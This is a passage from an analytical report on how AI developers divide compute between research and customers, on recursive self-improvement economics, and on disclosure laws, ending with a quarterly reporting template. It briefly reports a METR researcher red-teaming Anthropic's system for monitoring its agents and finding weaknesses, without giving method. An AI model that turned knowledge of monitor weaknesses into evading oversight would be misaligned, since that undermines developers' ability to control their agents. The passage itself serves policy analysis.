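Research compute needs funding. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity is available. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 19 per cent of its revenue on partner fees and marketing. If that share stayed the same, Anthropic would need revenue of about $128 billion a year to cover these expenses and the compute deals, which is 2.8 times its annualised second-quarter revenue.

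If each dollar of serving compute still brought in $6.84, as in the first half of 2026, Anthropic could earn $128 billion by spending $18.7 billion on serving paying customers. That spending is 18 per cent of the $103 billion, so customers could fund a research share of up to 82 per cent. If competition halved revenue per dollar of serving compute, they could fund at most 64 per cent, which is less than Anthropic's research share in the first half. Salaries and free users would lower both limits.

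Investors can fund a higher research share for a while. Anthropic's $131 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover the five deals for about 15 months with no revenue. But a high research share still depends on investors expecting the research to lead to sales.

The reported plans for future compute at OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how much will go to research and how much to customers. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. IBTimes UK reports that some of Anthropic's committed spending falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, but the company redacted the total. An outside estimate of $807 billion combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

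### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The case for research would be much stronger if each improvement in AI made the next one come faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this would happen. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster without any increase in staff, training compute or other outside inputs.

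The loop they study has three links. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. They multiply the strengths of the links:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up by itself. If it is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one, and lasting growth needs more people or chips.

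Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have been tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which makes the third term 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

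To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no speedup at the time of the first model and a fourfold speedup by the time of the second, a figure that Anthropic's staff reported for another recent model. That is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though they think it is getting stronger.

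The calculation depends heavily on uncertain inputs. They consider the fourfold speedup very likely to be too high. A survey they cite found gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would then be enough. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

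A self-sustaining loop would give developers a strong reason to move chips from customers to research, because early gains would compound. Without such a loop, developers need ever more compute to keep up the pace of progress, and sales help pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues include this commercial loop in a fuller version of their model, in which better AI raises a developer's revenue and the developer uses it to buy more chips. AI progress could therefore accelerate while customers keep their share of the compute.

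### Experiments or agents

A developer also has to divide its research budget between experiments and the agents that design and run them. It gets the most progress when the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of progress. Under the paper's assumptions, if an input takes 30 per cent of a well-planned budget, increasing that input by 1 per cent increases research effort by 0.3 per cent.

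This gives another way to estimate the strength of the loop. Older research on trading training for inference implies that one extra point on the capabilities index is equivalent to running roughly 15 to 30 per cent more agents. If developers spent their entire research budgets on agents, including the part now spent on salaries, a point would add 15 to 30 per cent to research effort. If they spent half, a point would add 7.5 to 15 per cent. On this reasoning, the loop can't pass the 15 per cent threshold until developers spend at least about half their research budgets on running agents.

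The rule also casts doubt on the 9 per cent estimate. To gain that much per point, developers would have to spend 30 to 60 per cent of their research budgets on agents. At OpenAI, coding agents used at most 1 per cent of research compute as recently as January 2026. Either the staff greatly overstated their own speedup, or developers were still buying far less agent time than would have been worthwhile. The growth in OpenAI's use since then fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

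As agents improve, how the developer splits its budget between agents and experiments depends on whether agents can replace experiments. If every new idea needs a large training run to test it, better agents would produce more ideas to test, and the developer would want to spend more on test runs. If agents could instead predict which ideas would fail, the developer could run fewer tests and spend more on agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but its findings were inconclusive.

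OpenAI's researchers have been running more experiments as they use more agents. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had much more compute than when its records began in January 2025. If this pattern continues, agents and experiments will compete for the same research chips. A developer would then have to either move chips from serving customers to research, so that both can expand quickly, or accept slower research.

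### Two developers and the world's chips

The share of the world's AI compute that lies outside customer feedback also depends on how much of that compute the leading developers control. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and argues that they could take up most of the rest within several years.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world total and their share keeps growing by a third each year, it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. If they start with 15 per cent, it reaches 63 per cent in five years.

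Multiplying the two companies' share of the world's compute by their research share gives their contribution to the narrow count.

| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the world's compute | Research share of 45% | Research share of 60% | Research share of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| 40% | 18% | 24% | 30% |
| 80% | 36% | 48% | 60% |

The growing concentration of compute in these companies could easily outweigh a shift towards customers. If the share of their compute used for research fell from 60 to 45 per cent while their share of the world's compute doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, their research would still rise from 12 to 18 per cent of the world's compute.

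The world total would rise by less than the table implies if the two companies took chips from other developers' research. For example, when Anthropic rented Colossus 1, the narrow count already included any chips that SpaceXAI had been using for training. The count would rise if Anthropic did research on chips previously used to choose advertisements or serve another company's customers.

Epoch AI calls the calculation naive and doesn't predict that the two companies will reach 80 per cent. Long-term contracts tie up much of the compute they would have to take over. OpenAI's plans also imply slower growth. If "low double-digit" means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in the two previous years, although newer chips will provide more computing per watt.

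The economy also limits how fast developers' computing power can grow. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Once the leading developers have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. It considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the leading developers' growth will have to slow, and research and customers will compete more directly for chips.

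The AI 2027 compute forecast was close for December 2025, but its growth rate of 2.25-fold a year now looks too low because the world's stock of AI compute has been growing faster. The forecast puts that stock at about 41 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, while tripling from 16 million would give 48 million.

### Observations that would separate the two cases

An analyst can watch for several signs that research or customers are gaining.

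| What to watch | If research is gaining | If customers are gaining |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' part of the compute bill | Falls for several quarters | Rises for several quarters |
| Chips freed by more efficient software | Go to training and internal agents | Serve more requests |
| New capacity during a shortage | Goes to research while customers wait | Goes to customers first |
| Time from a model's first internal use to its release | Gets longer | Stays short |
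| Money for new chips | Comes from investors or from products made with unreleased models | Comes from selling access to models |

The compute bill is the best of these because Anthropic disclosed its own in its prospectus, and listed companies have to publish accounts regularly. If Anthropic's spending on research grew fourfold in a year and its spending on serving grew threefold, research's share of the bill would rise from 66 to 72 per cent. If those growth rates were swapped, the share would fall to 59 per cent. The 13-point gap is wider than the 7 points of uncertainty about free users in the first half of 2026, so one year of accounts could distinguish the two cases, provided that Anthropic didn't change how it divides the cost of shared chips.

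The other signs are easier to misread. A developer may delay a release out of caution, as Anthropic did with Mythos, without giving research any more chips. Prices could rise because customers want more or because the developer is keeping more chips for itself. Strong demand is the likelier explanation if serving compute is also growing quickly, but if serving compute is flat while total compute grows, the developer is probably favouring research. If research's share rises while revenue falls, the developer may just be using chips it couldn't sell.

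## Which disclosure rules would make the share measurable

An analyst has to extrapolate more than half of the narrow count from two developers' accounts, and no large developer publishes how its own use divides among training, experiments, rollouts and staff. Developers could supply these figures, since they plan and pay for every chip they use. A disclosure rule helps if it requires them to report one of the missing figures to somebody who can use it, before the figure is out of date.

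### What the AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, meaning the risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply by describing how it monitors its coding agents, without disclosing how many chips they use.

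The summaries are also confidential. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, and the annual report that the office must send to legislators from 2027 covers only critical safety incidents, so the public wouldn't see a developer's compute split even if the developer volunteered it in a summary. The transparency report that a developer must publish with each new model gives the release date, languages, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments, but no compute figures.

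New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use, according to Kwon and Casper, who examined the frontier AI rules as they stood in January 2026. It also requires large developers to register with the state's financial regulator and renew every two years. New York can use the register to identify which companies to question, but the register does not show what those companies run internally. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

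Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage, auditors may see all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones, though developers may make them read sensitive papers on site. But auditors check compliance with the act, which doesn't require developers to disclose how they divide their compute, so they have no reason to add up chip-hours.

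The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with how developers use their own models. Measure 7.1, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires a company that signs the code to describe how a model has been and will be used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. A sentence saying that the model writes training data and tests its successors would probably satisfy this requirement. Kwon and Casper point out that these detailed reports are due when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal system, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety process.

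The EU's AI Act also requires some developers to disclose how much compute they used for pretraining, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). That figure leaves out most of the narrow count, because final training runs took only 10 to 23 per cent of research compute at the three developers with published estimates.

The American laws also contain numbers, but only as thresholds. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, running at 40 per cent of its rated 8-bit speed, could have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 20 hours. Someone who knows only that a company has crossed that threshold therefore knows almost nothing about how it uses its chips for the rest of the year.

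| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it requires on internal use | Who sees it | Missing number it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Summaries of risk assessments, usually every quarter | State officials | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration | State officials | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | State officials, auditors, and the public in part | None |
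| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force since August 2025 | A description of use, and some training compute | EU officials | Part of training compute |
| Securities filings | In force for listed companies | Nothing specific, but accounts may show the cost of compute | Everyone | Research share in dollars, for some developers |

### What investors learn

Securities law has revealed more about quantity than any AI law, although legislators wrote it to protect investors. Compute is an AI developer's largest cost, and investors want to know whether sales will cover it. Anthropic's prospectus therefore gave its total compute bill and its cost of revenue, the two figures used to estimate its research share. Such figures are public, and a listed company has to update its accounts every quarter.

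Company accounts don't separate chip use by engineers from chip use by training runs, because investors don't need that breakdown. They also don't show how Anthropic divides the cost of shared chips, or what the AI labs at Google and Meta spend. Private companies publish no accounts.

A securities regulator could fix much of this by requiring any listed company that develops large models to report its compute spending by purpose, separately for its AI lab, and to state how it divides the cost of shared chips. The figures would still be in dollars, so expensive short-term rentals in a single quarter could distort them. The regulator would also have to show that investors need the information. That should be easy for Anthropic but harder for Alphabet, because advertising still pays for Alphabet's research.

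### Gaps around internal use

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that explain why laws on AI models produce so little information about internal use, and each gap affects measurement.

One problem is that the scope of the rules is unclear. Product rules usually apply from the time a product reaches the market, but a model can do important work without leaving the company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it or how far they rely on it. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, covers developers whether or not they release a model, but its ban on unapproved deployment applies only when the model leaves the developer's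 custody. A threshold in chip-hours would at least give "extensively" the same meaning at every company.

Disclosures can also miss changes made between assessments. A developer might assess an internal model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. If the company judges each change too small to matter, it need not update its disclosures, even if the model is far more capable by March. This is a much less serious problem for reporting a quantity than for assessing risk. A meter that adds up chip-hours gives the right total however often the model changes, provided that it runs continuously, including before release.

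Finally, officials can't ask about systems they don't know exist, and an internal system may leave no public trace. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which company to ask. Chips are easier to detect than models, because chip sales and power use are partly visible from outside. If a developer reported half the chip-hours implied by its suppliers' sales and its power supply, a regulator would have reason to investigate.

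Kwon and Casper suggest that the law could apply to a system once its total inference compute passes a set threshold, however the company labels the work. They warn that such a threshold might not match the risk, since a small system can be dangerous and a large one harmless. It would still force developers to meter their own inference. To make the share measurable, the law would have to require developers to report the metered total as well as the fact that a system had passed the threshold.

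### Reporting the share of internal inference

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. One is what proportion of a developer's internal inference runs on internally deployed models rather than its other models. A developer could answer in operations, chip-hours or tokens, and would give the average for the month before publication. Outsiders could use the answer to judge how capable the internal models are, because giving a model more compute per task can make it perform far better than expected from its training alone.

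This figure wouldn't reveal the narrow count, because it is a proportion of internal inference, not of all compute. Two developers that each run 80 per cent of their internal inference on such models would report the same figure, even if internal inference used 5 per cent of one company's chips and 40 per cent of the other's.

The answer also depends on how a developer reads the definition. In the earlier example, 40 of the developer's 100 units of tokens were internal. The model on sale counts as internally deployed, so the developer could answer 100 per cent. But the paper also describes the question as comparing internally deployed models with public ones. On that reading, only the 3 units from the unreleased model count, and the answer is 7.5 per cent. If the developer counted privileged tasks instead of models, it would report 35 of the 40 units, or 87.5 per cent.

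The one-month average also leaves gaps. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, so a quarterly report would cover only a third of the quarter. A developer could finish a burst of internal work in the first two months and report only the third month, when internal use was low. Reporting all three months would fix this with almost no extra work.

They do not include the question among the four they would ask first, which they chose because the benefits are large and the cost or risk to the company is small. One of those four is what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. If developers also reported the number of changes, that number would be the best available count of consequential decisions inside a developer.

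### Measuring the automation of research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for how far AI has automated AI research. One of them, which comes close to the narrow count, would have a developer report its compute for pretraining, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. All of these except external deployment belong in the narrow count. The only obvious omission is compute used by staff outside research, such as lawyers.

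They think the metric is quite feasible, because companies already track compute to control costs and reserve chips months ahead for pretraining. The main difficulty is sorting the work into categories. They suggest one program could label every job that staff submit to a chip cluster, and another could sort the logs of internal agents and chats.

They would measure compute in operations, but chip-hours are better for this purpose, for the reasons given in the comparison of units.

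Another of the metrics would be easier to collect and less sensitive:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ all research spending

An analyst could use the capital share to separate compute from salaries in the research spending a company reports. If a developer spent $10 billion on research and reported a capital share of 60 per cent, its research compute cost $6 billion. If compute for serving users cost another $3 billion, research made up 67 per cent of its compute spending. The capital share alone is harder to interpret, because it also rises when chips become more expensive.

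*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises these metrics because Chan and colleagues don't say what level of automation would be excessive. It adds that Anthropic, which publishes some similar figures, hasn't proposed a threshold either. This is a weakness if the aim is to decide when to limit automated research. The argument from paying customers doesn't need a threshold, because any reliable value of the share would show how much of a developer's AI work the argument covers.

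### Outside evaluators inside the company

Figures that developers collect about themselves need checking. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations could check the results or collect the data themselves.

Developers have already given outsiders access to their internal systems and models. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint report on risk in early 2026. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse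 Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

These evaluators examine models and safeguards, but they could also measure compute. An evaluator would need to read the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips and compare the total with invoices from cloud companies. A few days of work each quarter might be enough once the categories were defined.

However, access doesn't guarantee publication, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. An agreement with an embedded evaluator should therefore list the totals the evaluator may publish without asking.

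### Objections to disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep their compute split secret. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing it could expose a company's research strategy or alert competitors to a new training run well before the model's release. They say developers could instead publish normalised figures or broad summaries and give the details to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements.

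This reply is weaker for publicly traded developers, because a percentage hides the absolute amount only while the total is secret. Anyone can multiply such a developer's percentage by its published compute bill. Combining categories would hide more. If training, experiments and synthetic data appear as one public figure, a competitor can't easily tell a new training run from a month of heavy testing. Publishing a quarter late would also make the figure less useful to competitors, but not much less useful to anyone checking the argument based on paying customers.

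Disclosure could also speed up a race, since a company that sees a rival move chips to internal research may do the same. Charnock and colleagues would have companies report such figures privately to regulators when publishing them might have this effect. They also call the danger minimal because transparency would improve outside oversight of safety. That argument is weak, since better oversight of a rival doesn't remove the incentive to catch up with it. Private reporting would avoid the problem, but then the public couldn't use the number. It may also come too late, because OpenAI has already announced how fast its internal coding agents' share of research compute is growing, which is a stronger signal to competitors than a quarterly total.

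Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals as a compromise. If the total covered only two developers, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's, but with five, each would learn only the combined figure for the other four. An industry total could replace the narrow count in the combined estimate, though it wouldn't show which developer was moving away from its customers.

Charnock and colleagues don't estimate the cost to developers, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the system. The burden of a simple split between customers' requests and other work seems modest, since developers must already separate the two to bill customers. Dividing staff use by task would take more effort because it would mean sorting employees' conversations with the model, which some employees would resent.

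The hardest objection to answer is that companies could game the rules. A company could give an outside tester access to an internal agent and count the agent's work as serving customers, or classify idle chips as capacity for users. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because SB 53 creates a written record that officials can use if a safety claim proves false. But choosing a favorable category may not count as making a false statement. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and a developer's own safety framework, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

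Fixed categories that add up to an independently checked total would be a better safeguard. A developer could still move chip-hours from one category to another, but it couldn't leave them out. The Illinois audit could provide the check. If legislators added a compute split to the act's requirements, the auditors who start work in 2028 would have to verify it, and the rules on access and confidentiality would already exist.

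### Government and self-hosted use

State AI laws won't reveal much about government use. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Governments themselves therefore have to provide the measurements.

For civilian agencies, the simplest change would be to add three columns to the inventories they publish each year, which now list AI uses but not their size. Each agency would report the tokens processed per month, the chips reserved for the work, and whether the model runs on the agency's own machines. Agencies that buy access by the token could copy the token count from their bills.

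Defence and intelligence agencies could report the same numbers in a classified annex to the legislative committees that oversee them. The committees could then publish only a range. For American federal use, ranges of under 20,000 H100-equivalents, 20,000 to 100,000 and over 100,000 would distinguish the low, middle and high estimates. Ranges this wide would reveal little to an adversary, although a move from one to another might suggest a new programme. The committees would have to trust the agencies' figures unless their own staff could inspect the records.

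Measuring self-hosting is harder because many people choose it for privacy. The makers of programs such as Ollama and vLLM could ask users to share a monthly token count, without any text or model names. Each machine could add a random number to its count before sending it. If the random numbers had a standard deviation of a million tokens, averaging over 100,000 machines would reduce the error in the average to about 3,000 tokens per machine. This would hide a laptop's usage, but not that of a company server that processes 3 billion tokens a month, and such servers probably account for most self-hosted use. Banks and hospitals would also be the least likely to take part, so the count would be biased as well as incomplete.

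A national statistics office could reach those organisations better by running the survey of reserved chips suggested earlier. Statistics offices already collect confidential business data and publish only totals. The first results might take a year, and some companies would have to guess, but even rough answers would help.

Governments could also require chip sellers and cloud companies to report large sales and rentals by type of buyer. These reports would show where chips went but not what they ran, unless buyers also had to declare a purpose. This rule would pose the greatest privacy risk, because it would create a register of who owns powerful computers, which officials could misuse or hackers could steal. Limiting the rule to buyers with at least 100 chips would exempt small offices and hobbyists, who hardly affect the estimate.

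### A reporting template

Each developer would complete the page below every quarter, with separate figures for each month. The developer would report H100-equivalent hours on all the chips it uses, including rented ones, but not on chips it rents to others. It would classify each hour by who receives the output, regardless of which model runs. If a cloud company uses its own chips to serve the developer's models, the developer would say so in a note.

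The example covers a 30-day month at the hypothetical developer from the comparison of units, which has 100,000 H100-equivalents. The division among lines 3 to 6 is invented for illustration.

| Line | Use of chips | Example (millions of hours) | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answering paying users | 32.4 | Public |
| 2 | Answering free users | 0 | Public |
| 3 | Final training runs, except rollouts | 4.0 | Regulator and auditor |
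| 4 | Rollouts and grading | 10.4 | Regulator and auditor |
| 5 | Writing synthetic data | 4.0 | Regulator and auditor |
| 6 | Experiments, tests and abandoned runs | 17.6 | Regulator and auditor |
| 7 | Staff and their agents | 3.6 | Regulator and auditor |
| 8 | **All work without an outside user (lines 3 to 7)** | **39.6** | Public |
| 9 | Idle chips, including those kept ready for users | 0 | Public |
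| 10 | **Total (lines 1, 2, 8 and 9), checked against invoices** | **72.0** | Public |
| 11 | Part of line 7 that ran on unreleased models | 0.4 | Regulator and auditor |
| 12 | Changes to the training pipeline, and how many an expert reviewed | Two counts, not hours | Regulator and auditor |

share of compute in the narrow count = line 8 ÷ (line 1 + line 2 + line 8) = 39.6 ÷ 72.0 = 55%
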